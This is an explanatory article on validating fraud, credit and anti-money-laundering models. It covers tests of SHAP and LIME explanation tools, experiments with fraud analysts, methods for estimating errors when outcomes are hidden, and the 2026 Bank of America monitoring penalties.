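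Stripe's move to a neural network doesn't show how much accuracy an opaque model adds in detecting card fraud. Outsiders don't know Radar's recall, so they can't compare its false positives with those of a readable model that catches as much fraud. A small gain could matter most in payment fraud because of the volume. If a black box lowered the false positive rate from 0.12% to 0.10% at the same recall, it would wrongly flag about 200 fewer payments per million legitimate ones.

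### A comparison that would settle the question

A bank could measure how much accuracy an opaque model adds for its own customers by giving two teams the same records and the same amount of time. One team would build the best interpretable model it could, including new inputs and interactions between pairs of inputs, and the other would build a black box. The bank would test both models on data from later months, set their thresholds so that each caught the same share of fraud, and count the legitimate payments each one blocked.

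Suppose a readable model and a black box each catch 600 of 1,000 frauds, but the readable model blocks 2,400 legitimate payments and the black box blocks 2,000. If 900 of those are blocked only by the readable model and 500 only by the black box, the difference of 400 has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √1,400 ≈ 73. The bank could be confident that the black box was better in those months. It should also split the 400 by type of customer, because if the advantage is confined to payments abroad, a black box might be justified only for those payments.

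The same test in credit would need outcomes for applicants the lender now refuses. It would also need to compare the newest foundation models with an additive model that has carefully prepared inputs, which Baesens and colleagues' benchmark doesn't do.

The main practical advantage of readable models is that staff can find and correct their faults, which a test on stored data still does not measure. The bank could measure this by running both models on live payments for a year, with each screening a random half, and letting both teams repair their models as problems appear. If the readable model's team finds faults sooner, that model may block fewer honest customers over the year, even though it was less accurate at the start.

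## Whether explanations are accurate and help people decide

A bank that keeps a black-box model for its extra accuracy usually promises to explain the model's outputs. That promise means little unless the explanations describe the model correctly and help the people who read them. Rudin expects post-hoc explanations to be wrong too often to trust, while their supporters think an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Tests on lending and fraud models provide some evidence that the explanations are accurate, but much less that they are useful.

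### Why there is no agreed correct explanation

A lender can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but no later event shows whether an explanation of the prediction was right. Even complete knowledge of the model may not be enough to tell.

Suppose a model starts everyone at a 10% risk of default. It adds 20 percentage points if the applicant has missed a card payment, a loan payment or both, and another 5 points if her credit history is short. An applicant with all three problems gets a predicted risk of 35%. SHAP splits the 20 points equally between the two kinds of missed payment and gives 5 to the short history.

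A method that changes one input at a time gives a different answer. Removing either the missed card payment or the missed loan payment alone leaves the risk at 35%, because the other missed payment is enough to keep it there. Only a longer credit history would lower the risk, so this method attributes the risk solely to the short history.

Both explanations describe the formula correctly. SHAP shows the applicant what made her risky, and the other method shows her which single change would help. A researcher who tests explanations by changing one input at a time will conclude that SHAP's explanation is wrong for this applicant, while one who removes both missed payments together will see her risk fall to 15% and conclude that it is right.

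Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. There is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. An explanation may also misrepresent the model's decision, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. Finally, explanations can be plausible but misleading, and a firm can manipulate a model to produce such explanations.

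US credit law provides part of a standard. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites two rules in the official commentary on Regulation B. The reasons in an adverse action notice must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A letter that listed only the short history would break the second rule if the missed payments were principal reasons. But the commentary doesn't require a particular method for deciding which reasons are principal, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two methods.

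The same paper argues that the reason a lender gives must be the real one, not just a plausible one, because Congress intended the notices partly to discourage discrimination. Otherwise, a lender could cite a short credit history when it actually refused the applicant because of a protected characteristic such as race.

Sudjianto and Burakov caution that contributions can add up exactly to the gap between an applicant and a comparison group even if the lender chose an unsuitable group.

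### Testing explanation tools on lending models

Researchers can still find out whether an explanation tool does better than guessing. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested commercial and free tools on credit models. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, ran the study jointly with researchers at Stanford. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation.

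The team trained the models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The simpler models included a logistic regression with a small set of inputs. The complex ones were a boosted-tree model and a neural network, each with hundreds of inputs. The team then picked 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted default risk was above 10%, treated them as refused, and had each tool identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

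In one test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for those four inputs. If the model would accept this second applicant, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In another test, they improved the four inputs and recorded whether the predicted risk fell below 10%. They repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

| | SHAP | LIME | Random inputs |
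|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants accepted, complex models (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refusals reversed by improving the four inputs, complex models (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusals reversed by improving the four inputs, logistic regression (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, and in the worst case it did worse than chance, with 42% of similar applicants accepted. It did much better on the logistic regression, the model that least needed explaining, and beat SHAP there on the second test. Blattner and colleagues suggest this may be because LIME fits a straight-line formula around each case.

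The SHAP column covers only tools that picked the inputs with the largest contributions towards refusal. Other tools used SHAP but ranked contributions by size, whether they raised or lowered the applicant's risk. If a long employment record lowered an applicant's risk by 6 points and a late payment raised it by 5, such a tool would list the employment record first among the reasons for refusing her. With one of these tools, the complex models accepted 24% of similar applicants. A lender could easily make this mistake when setting up the software, and an applicant would have trouble spotting it.

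The first test can also pass a tool that names the wrong input. Suppose a model relies on missed card payments but the tool names missed loan payments. People who miss one often miss the other, so a similar applicant will probably be refused too, and the tool will pass. To guard against this, the researchers changed the input most closely correlated with each input the tool had named. On the complex models, the inputs that the better SHAP tools named always moved the prediction more than the correlated inputs did. LIME's inputs did so in only 56% of comparisons.

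These results weaken Rudin's claim that people can't tell which explanations to trust, at least when choosing between tools. A lender could run the same tests on its own model and reject any tool that barely beats random inputs. But the tests can't show that the four reasons given to a particular applicant are the right ones. Blattner and colleagues say that without a ground truth, they can only compare the tools with each other and with benchmarks such as random inputs.

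Even good reasons may explain only a small part of a refusal. When the researchers improved the four inputs named by the better SHAP tools, 87% of refused applicants still scored above the threshold for refusal. This may be partly because some had started far above it and the researchers kept every change within the range seen in the data. But a model with hundreds of inputs also spreads its score over many small contributions, so the four largest may add up to very little.

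### Different tools, different reasons

Practitioners often find that explanation methods contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) summarizes their argument that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

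Blattner and colleagues counted disagreements between explanation tools in lending. For each refused applicant, they compared the four reasons from one tool with the four from another.

| Average number of reasons in common, out of four | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Any two tools | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Two of the better SHAP tools | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Two LIME tools | 1.1 | 0.3 |

For logistic regression (the first column), two tools typically agreed on fewer than two reasons out of four. This is the more surprising result because the model's weights show the effect of each input. A lender using such a model could calculate the reasons directly, without the tools, once it had chosen a comparison group.

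Some of the disagreement between tools is harmless. One tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late, but a refusal letter would describe both as late mortgage payments. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories, two of the better SHAP tools shared 2.25 reasons on the complex models, up from 1.8. Broad categories also make chance agreement more likely, so the increase doesn't show that the tools had found the same cause.

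Agreement between two explanation tools is weak evidence that they are accurate, because both can have the same fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. A bank using such a model would less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but it would still have to test whether the explanations were accurate.

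Reasons can also change with the model. When Blattner and colleagues applied the same kind of SHAP tool to the boosted trees and the neural network, the two sets of four reasons had only 30% in common, even though the models had almost the same AUC (0.871 and 0.860). The tools weren't necessarily wrong, since the two models may rely on different patterns. But an applicant who is refused both before and after a lender replaces its model may get different reasons each time, even if her record hasn't changed.

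Retraining the same kind of model can have a similar effect. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a test that trains 100 versions of a credit card default model from different random starting points and compares how SHAP ranks the inputs in each. A lender could use a similar test on individual refusals. If late payments are the main reason in 95 of the 100 versions, the applicant can take that reason seriously. If they are the main reason in only 40, the reason given in the refusal letter depends partly on the random starting point, and the lender should look for a broader reason that holds across most versions.

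### Two experiments with fraud analysts

An accurate explanation still has to help someone make a decision. Two experiments tested whether explanations help the people who review doubtful card payments for a large online retailer. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, which had more realistic conditions. Both teams included researchers from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software.

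The retailer's system approves about 82% of payments automatically and rejects about 3%. Most of the payments that people review have scores in between, where the model's predictions are least certain. The same three professional analysts took part in both experiments but saw different payments each time.

The analysts first worked with only the details of each payment, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation too. The explanation listed the six inputs that had affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. It came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

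The first experiment made the score look harmful.

| First experiment | Accuracy | Frauds caught | False positive rate | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| With score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 s |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations recovered some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. The gain was not statistically significant in their own tests, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

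The accuracy figures also depend heavily on the share of fraud in the sample. The researchers made half the payments fraudulent, while the real share in the review queue is about 15%. The analysts let most payments through, which is sensible in their normal work but lowers accuracy when half the payments are fraudulent. If their error rates had stayed the same with 15% fraud, accuracy would have been about 77% with payment details only, 72% with the score and 78–80% with explanations. Accuracy would then have been slightly higher with explanations than with payment details alone, instead of lower.

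Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real 15% share and 500 payments per condition, up from 200 or 300. Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In one placebo condition, the explanations listed inputs picked at random, and in the other they listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

The second experiment also measured mistakes in money. "Percent dollar regret" is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

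regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments).

The 4 in the formula is the sale (1) plus future business worth three times as much (3). When an analyst blocks a legitimate payment, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. An approved fraud costs three times its value, nearly four times the expected loss from blocking a legitimate payment of the same size.

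This measure can rank decisions very differently from accuracy. Approving every payment in the queue would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But it would lose about 13% of possible revenue if frauds and legitimate payments were the same size on average, and the analysts lost less than that.

| Second experiment | Dollar regret | Time per payment | False positive rate | Frauds caught |
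|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 18.7% | 48.6% |
| With score | 8.9% | 51 s | 12.0% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 10.6% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 12.1% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 8.0% | 38.7% |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 10.0% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 9.5% | 29.9% |

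This time the score helped analysts decide faster, and they passed only 2.2% of payments to a senior colleague, compared with 5.9% without the score. The researchers counted each referral as ten extra minutes, so the fall in referrals accounts for roughly 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

The score also prevented a wrongly blocked payment for about 67 of every 1,000 honest customers in the queue. Dollar regret barely changed because the formula assigns a low cost to blocking an honest customer. A bank that also counted the trouble to customers would rate the score more highly.

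Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve dollar regret or any error rate, and it slowed the analysts down. With SHAP they took 16 seconds longer per payment, which would add about 44 hours of work a month for a team that reviews 10,000 payments a month.

Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME produced the most confidence and also the highest dollar regret, though the difference in regret could be due to chance. A bank that asked its staff whether they liked the explanations would have received encouraging feedback, but it would not have learned whether their decisions were any better.

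The content of the explanations seems to have made little difference to the analysts' decisions. They recognised that the random and irrelevant placebo explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were about as good as with the real ones. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another had checked each explanation carefully against the payment details.

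### What the experiments leave open

The second experiment was too small to prove that explanations have no effect. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The share that analysts caught fell from 49% with the score alone to 38% with SHAP, with a margin of error of about 16 points on the difference. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 5, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit from SHAP than against serious harm.

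The order of the conditions is another weakness. The analysts all worked first with the payment details, then with the score and last with the explanations, so practice might account for some of the time that the score seemed to save. They saw the SHAP explanations first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have got better at ignoring explanations by then. The analysts had also used the same kinds of explanation in the first experiment, which may partly account for the different results.

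The three analysts were all the fraud analysts the partner organisation had, but three are too few to represent the profession. They also saw only cases with uncertain model scores, where the evidence is usually mixed. An explanation of such a score may list reasons for and against fraud that the analyst can already see on the screen. It might help more with a confident score that is wrong, because a strange reason could reveal the mistake.

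Some explanations were also repetitive. In the first experiment, LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of its explanations. An analyst learns little about a particular payment from a reason that appears so often.

The experiments, together with Weerts and colleagues' similar result for SHAP, are a good reason not to count an on-screen explanation as a safeguard for honest customers. They apply less directly to money-laundering investigators, who have more time for each alert and could use an explanation to decide which records to open. They also didn't test whether explanations help a team group false alerts by cause.

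### Whether reasons help applicants and lenders

Refused applicants often want to know how to get approved next time. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to propose changes, ideally no more than four per applicant, that would get each of 3,000 applicants approved within a year. The companies knew which inputs could change in that time and how much they usually changed.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in the data |
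|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool got 98% of applicants approved by the boosted trees, but only by proposing an average of 235 changes per applicant, more than anyone could make. Tools that proposed only four changes got as few as 7% of applicants approved by the boosted trees and as few as 16% by the complex neural network.

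The test exaggerates the difficulty in one way, because many of the tools treated an applicant's balance, utilisation and several averages as separate changes, when paying off a credit card improves them all at once. It may also understate the difficulty, because she might pay off the card with another loan. Predicting the result of her action requires knowing how one part of her finances affects another, which the credit model doesn't show.

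As in Cheon and colleagues' example, the reasons given for a refusal were a poor guide to reversing it. For about 35% of applicants, none of the inputs that a company named as causes of the refusal were among those it proposed to change.

Explanations may help lenders less than they expect, because an explanation can correctly identify where a problem appears but suggest a fix that fails. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a shorter paper from the same project, tested whether explanations could help make a model fairer. Lenders have traditionally identified the inputs that contribute most to differences in approval between groups and removed them. In the tests, removing those inputs improved fairness little and made predictions substantially worse, probably because the remaining inputs carried much of the same information. Automated searches that balanced fairness against accuracy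 while building the model worked better.

### A trial large enough to give an answer

A better trial with fraud analysts is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in the share of frauds caught, starting from 49%, a bank would need about 1,570 frauds in each condition, using the usual significance test. If 15% of the queue is fraudulent, that means reviewing roughly 10,500 payments in each condition. Twenty analysts could split these into about 520 each, which would take each analyst about nine hours per condition at a minute per payment.

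Every analyst should work under four conditions in a random order: the score alone, the score with a real explanation, the score with a placebo explanation, and the score from an equally accurate interpretable model with its full calculation. This would take about a week of each analyst's time. Comparing each analyst's decisions across the conditions would keep differences in skill from distorting the result, but the bank should add some analysts because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

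Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts practice and feedback on their mistakes in each condition before measuring anything, since people may need time to learn when an explanation is useful. The bank should also plant known faults in some cases, such as a mislabelled salary or another customer's address. If explanations help people catch a model's mistakes, analysts who see real explanations should find more of these faults than those who see placebos. The bank should report the false positive rate beside the money lost, because a formula that gives honest customers little weight could hide a gain for them.

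A lender could run a similar trial with refusal letters. Every refused applicant would get the reasons the law requires, and a random half would also get a short list of realistic changes they could make. A year later, the lender would compare how many people in each group had corrected an error in their records, how many had got a loan, and how many of those were repaying it. The last figure matters because advice that helps people get the model's approval without making them better able to repay would leave both borrowers and the lender worse off.

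## Whether errors can be measured when the decision hides the outcome

A lender that sends more helpful refusal letters can follow the applicants who later get a loan, but it can't see whether the others would have repaid one. Outcomes are also missing in fraud detection and anti-money-laundering monitoring. When a bank blocks a card payment, there is no completed payment for the cardholder to dispute, so a dispute can't show whether it was fraudulent. Nobody investigates a customer whom the monitoring system didn't flag, and when a bank reports a customer to the authorities, it seldom learns the outcome.

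A bank that can't follow its model's reasoning needs to know how often the model is wrong, so the case for testing black-box models depends on filling this gap in the evidence. Several methods fill part of it, but each costs money, exposes someone to a loss or rests on an assumption the bank can't check.

### Selective labels

A model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues studied what happens when a decision determines which cases get a label. Their main example was bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

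The missing labels do harm because the people a lender approves often differ from the people it refuses, even when their records look the same. Suppose 100 applicants each have three missed payments, and 35 of them would default on a new loan. Loan officers approve only ten, mostly people who can show that they missed the payments while in hospital, and one of the ten defaults. The lender's data show a default rate of 10% for applicants with three missed payments, and a model trained on this data will learn that rate. If the lender then replaces the officers with the model and accepts anyone whose predicted risk is below 12%, it will approve all 100 applicants, and 35 of them will default.

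Errors that overstate risk last longer than errors that understate it. If a model exaggerates the risk of lending to people who have recently moved to the country, the lender refuses them all and never learns which of them would have repaid. Bad loans, by contrast, eventually default, so the lender can count them. The hidden errors in credit are therefore mostly false positives, whereas in anti-money-laundering work they are mostly false negatives, because investigators look at the customers the system flags and ignore the rest.

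Lakkaraju and colleagues propose using differences between decision makers to partly make up for missing outcomes. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two officers, 1,000 each. The lenient officer approves 900, of whom 90 default. The strict one approves 700, of whom 49 default, or 7%. To test a model, the lender removes from the lenient officer's 900 loans the 200 that the model scores as riskiest. If 60 of those 200 defaulted, 30 of the remaining 700 did, or 4.3%. The model would have approved as many people as the strict officer, with fewer defaults.

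This comparison costs almost nothing, since the lender has already made the loans. But it requires applicants to be randomly assigned to officers who differ in strictness, and the lender learns nothing from it about the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused. A lender that applies one automatic threshold to everyone cannot make this comparison, because it judges all applicants equally strictly.

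### Fraud labels that arrive late

Card issuers eventually learn the outcome of most payments they approve. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), distinguish two sources of labels. Investigators quickly label the small number of payments that the system flags. The bank can label the rest only after the cardholder complains or enough time passes without a complaint.

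Reporting delays make recent fraud look rarer than it is. Suppose 1,000 of September's payments are fraudulent and cardholders have reported 600 of them by the end of the month. If the bank retrains its model on 1 October and treats every undisputed payment as legitimate, it will mislabel the other 400 frauds in the training data. The model will learn to score similar payments as safer than they are.

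The bank could wait three months for nearly all the disputes to arrive, but its model would then be trained without data on the methods criminals adopted in the meantime. It could instead correct an early count for frauds not yet reported. If past records show that 60% of frauds are reported this quickly, 600 reports imply 600/0.6 = 1,000 frauds. This correction works only if cardholders notice new kinds of fraud as fast as old ones. If a gang starts making small monthly charges that people overlook, and only 30% of 1,000 frauds are reported in time, the bank will receive 300 reports and estimate 500 frauds.

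Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on the investigators' recent verdicts and another on the older, delayed labels, then average their scores. Training a single model on both kinds of label works less well because the many older cases outweigh the few recent verdicts. The verdicts also cover only payments that an earlier model flagged as suspicious, so they poorly represent payments in general.

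### Random holdouts

When a bank blocks a payment, it can't see what would have happened if the payment had gone through. Some wrongly blocked customers call to complain, but others use a different card and say nothing. The most reliable way to estimate how many payments are wrongly blocked is a random holdout, in which the bank lets through a small random share of the payments it would normally block and waits to see which ones cardholders dispute.

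In the earlier validation example, the model flagged 3,000 of every million payments for blocking. Suppose the bank releases one in ten of those with a fraud probability between 4% and 20% but, to limit its losses, only one in 50 of the riskier ones.

| Predicted probability | Payments the model would block | Released | Frauds among those released | Payments each one stands for | Estimated frauds |
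|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Above 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 3,000 | 220 | 22 | | 620 |

A simple count of the released payments would be misleading. Only 22 of the 220 were fraudulent, which suggests that 90% of the model's flags are false. But the bank released safer payments far more often than risky ones. To correct for this, it weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release:

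estimated frauds = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if payment i was fraudulent and 0 if it was not, and πᵢ is the chance that the bank would release it. This gives 620 frauds among the 3,000 payments, so the false alert share is about 79%.

Large weights make the estimate less certain. Since each released payment in the riskier band represents 50, one more fraud among the 20 released there would add 50 to the total. The margin of error on the 620 is about 230, almost all from that band. The bank could reduce it by releasing more of the riskiest payments, which are also the most expensive to release.

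At the costs used earlier ($480 for a missed fraud and $20 for a false decline), the 22 frauds cost $10,560, while approving the 198 legitimate payments saves $3,960. The holdout therefore has a net cost of $6,600 per million payments. This is almost half of the black box's $15,000 advantage over its readable challenger in the same example, although the bank would need a holdout for the challenger too.

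The formula works only if every kind of payment has some chance of release. A bank that always blocks suspicious payments above $5,000 will learn nothing about false positives among them. The formula also fails if staff choose which payments to release, because they would pick the ones that look safe and bring back the problem of the loan officers.

Holdouts are harder to justify in lending. Suppose a lender makes 500 loans of $5,000 to applicants it would normally refuse, and 100 of them default. If it loses $3,000 on each default and earns $500 on each of the other loans, the experiment costs $100,000, and the lender may wait two years for the result. The 100 people who default also end up with debts and damaged credit records. The lender could offer $500 loans instead, but people who can repay $500 may not be able to repay $5,000.

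But 400 people in this experiment get and repay a loan that the model would have denied them. If nearly all the applicants in one group repay, the lender has found a group of false positives that testing on approved loans would not have revealed.

### Reject inference and later credit records

Lenders that don't want to make such loans can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on its approved borrowers, uses the model to predict which refused applicants would have defaulted, and adds those predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes.

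The method assumes that refused and approved applicants with the same recorded inputs are equally likely to default. In the example of the 100 applicants with three missed payments, it would apply the 10% default rate of the ten approved borrowers to the 90 people the officers refused. Some lenders multiply the rate to get a higher one for refused applicants, but their choice of multiplier then determines the estimated default rate for that group.

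| Assumed default rate among the 90 refused | Estimated defaults among them | Default rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as approved borrowers | 9 | 10% |
| Twice as high | 18 | 19% |
| Four times as high | 36 | 37% |

The last line is close to the true figure of 35%, but the lender cannot know that. All three assumptions fit its records equally well, because the records contain no outcomes for the 90. Adding the guesses to the training data can make things worse, since a validator may later mistake them for evidence. The lender should keep the guesses separate and show how its conclusions change under each assumption.

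The problem is most severe when a lender makes no exceptions to its threshold. If it has never lent to anyone with more than two missed payments, its model has to extrapolate for people with three or four. In a logistic regression, the predicted risk keeps rising with each missed payment, while boosted trees usually give four missed payments the same risk as two. A validator who reads an additive model can see where the data for missed payments run out. A gap in the data for some combination of inputs is much harder to find in a neural network.

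Credit bureau records, which Blattner and Nelson used in their mortgage study, show whether some refused applicants repaid later debts. Suppose a lender looks up 1,000 people it refused and finds that 400 got a similar loan elsewhere, of whom 60 defaulted. If the other 600 would have defaulted at the same 15% rate, then 850 of the 1,000 would have repaid and were false positives. But the 600 may be riskier, since no other lender approved them. If 40% of them would have defaulted, there were only 700 false positives.

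Evidence from other lenders has other weaknesses. The second lender may have charged more, which itself makes default more likely, and someone who keeps up with a credit card might still fall behind on a mortgage. The method also works less well as more lenders use the same vendor's scores. If they all do, they will refuse the same people, and the credit bureau will have no new loans to those people to report.

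### Below-threshold testing

In anti-money-laundering monitoring, a bank can look for missed cases without accepting anyone it would otherwise turn away, because the evidence is already in its files. It investigates a random sample of customers the system did not flag, as if it had flagged them. Suppose the system leaves 1,000,000 customers unflagged, and investigators examine 2,000 of them and find four whose activity the bank should have reported. That rate, 0.2%, implies about 2,000 missed customers among the million.

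Four cases are too few for the usual margin-of-error formula. A better method is to find the true rates at which a result this extreme would be unlikely. A sample of 2,000 would contain four or more suspicious customers about 2.5% of the time if 550 of the million were suspicious, and four or fewer about 2.5% of the time if 5,100 were. The 95% range for the number of missed customers is therefore roughly 550 to 5,100.

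If the system's alerts led investigators to 900 suspicious customers in the same period, its recall is about 900/2,900, or 31%. Given the range, it could be as low as 15% or as high as 62%. A sample with no suspicious customers would not prove that the system works well, because the system could still plausibly have missed up to about 1,500 of them, which would put recall below 40%. This estimate uses the same rule of thumb as the checks of a language model's closed alerts.

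Missed customers are so rare that investigators would have to examine 48,000 customers to find around 96, the number needed to estimate the total to within about 20%. At half an hour per customer, that would take 14 people a full year.

A bank can learn more from fewer investigations by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of the million customers score just below the threshold, and investigators examine 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest.

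| | Customers | Suspicious, out of 1,000 examined | Estimated number missed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 800 to 1,200 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 1 | 990 | 25 to 5,500 |

The sample gives a good estimate for customers just below the threshold. If the bank lowered the threshold to include them, one in ten of the new alerts would be worthwhile. A bank that samples only near the threshold can therefore decide whether to move it. But it still knows little about how many suspicious customers have low scores, so its overall recall, the share of suspicious customers it catches, remains uncertain.

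Below-threshold tests also rely on investigators' judgement. If investigators recognise only half of the suspicious customers whose files they open, the sample of 2,000 contained about eight suspicious customers, and the system missed about 4,000 overall. Investigators would also have closed alerts on another 900 as false, so the share of suspicious customers that the bank detects would fall to about 16%. All these figures count customers who warranted a suspicious activity report (SAR), not proven launderers.

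Police enquiries provide an additional check that takes little extra work. If a bank receives subpoenas about 300 customers and its system had already flagged 100 of them, the system detected a third of that group. The police don't choose customers at random, so the figure may not apply to other customers, but they also don't share the habits of the bank's own investigators.

### The Bank of America and Merrill Lynch cases

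Bank of America ran below-threshold tests for years and was slow to act on the results. On 13 October 2026, the US Treasury announced penalties against the bank, which admitted to wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) summarises the consent order by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which contains the main findings.

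The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, had settled a related case in June with Merrill Lynch, a brokerage the bank owns. *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026) covers April 2020 to September 2024. Merrill did not admit the findings.

Both cases concern Event Processor, the bank's own monitoring software. It collected alerts from automated systems and employees, grouped them by customer and gave each group a risk score. When a group reached 20 points, the software opened a case for investigators. New alerts could raise a lower score, but alerts older than 13 months dropped out without anyone investigating them. According to Legal 500, the 20-point threshold was originally based on "stakeholder judgment", and some high-risk factors earned only one point. If points simply added up, a customer who set off a one-point alert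 every month would never have scored much above 13.

Event Processor was a points system, and the findings don't depend on whether the bank used AI. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) write that the bank's automated systems followed fixed rules programmed by its own investigators, and that it is unclear whether the bank used AI. Like Michigan's system, Event Processor shows that rules may go uncorrected even when people can read them.

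The bank regularly sampled groups of alerts that scored below 20 points and estimated what share would have led to a SAR. FinCEN found that the share for groups just below the threshold ranged from 38% to 45%. This is far above the 14% of retail banking alerts that led to a SAR in EY's survey, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because a group could contain several alerts.

The tests also showed that the scores ranked some groups wrongly. The SEC found that some groups below the 20-point threshold had a higher estimated yield of SARs than groups at or above it. If the points had measured risk well, yields would have risen with the score. Lowering the threshold would bring more of the missed groups to investigators but leave the ranking wrong. To correct the ranking, the bank had to give more points to the factors it had underrated.

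In 2021 the bank recalibrated the system and, on balance, reduced the points. Because the threshold stayed at 20, this had the same effect as raising it. For example, if the points for a group that scored 21 fell by a tenth, its score would drop to 18.9 and no case would open. According to Legal 500, the bank framed the change as "case load reduction" and treated some loss of SARs as "permissible".

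A bank can reasonably accept some missed cases, since any threshold short of investigating everyone will miss some. But it should decide how many it can accept before it sees the cost of preventing them, and for most of the period Bank of America had no objective limit. A bank also has less freedom to accept misses here than under the cost rule for card fraud, because the law requires it to report suspicious activity that it knows about or has reason to suspect. The SEC concluded that the test results had given Merrill reason to suspect that some of the uninvestigated groups would lead to suspicious activity reports.

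In 2023 the bank's head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the controls. The second test found that the system was "working as intended". Repeating a test can be legitimate if the first was flawed, but a bank that keeps only the better result will mislead itself about how well the system works. If a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two. Validators should report both results and explain why they differ.

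The bank finally lowered the threshold in December 2023. It then reviewed past activity and found nearly 8,900 SARs that it should have filed, involving almost $4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* gives the regulators' larger figure of more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank reported late, and notes that suspicion alone doesn't establish a crime.

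The cost of lowering the threshold helps explain the delay. The bank expected the change to double investigations and require about 750 more staff. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion* puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month, or roughly one per new employee each working day. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs and that its managers had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem. In a statement reported in KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), the bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime.

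### Gaps that the tests could not show

Sampling low-scoring groups can find only activity that triggered at least one alert. FinCEN found that Event Processor covered deposits of money orders and similar instruments poorly, so many of these deposits would not have been in any group to sample. Two online car auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. These formed about 220,000 suspicious sets worth over $660 million, many totaling just under $3,000 each, the amount at which identification rules apply. A bank can find such gaps by sampling from all customers and products, including those with no alerts.

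For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police enquiries had prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. Legal 500 treats such a high share as a warning that a bank's own monitoring is missing activity. The warning would have been useful here because the share did not depend on the points or on the bank's choice of sample.

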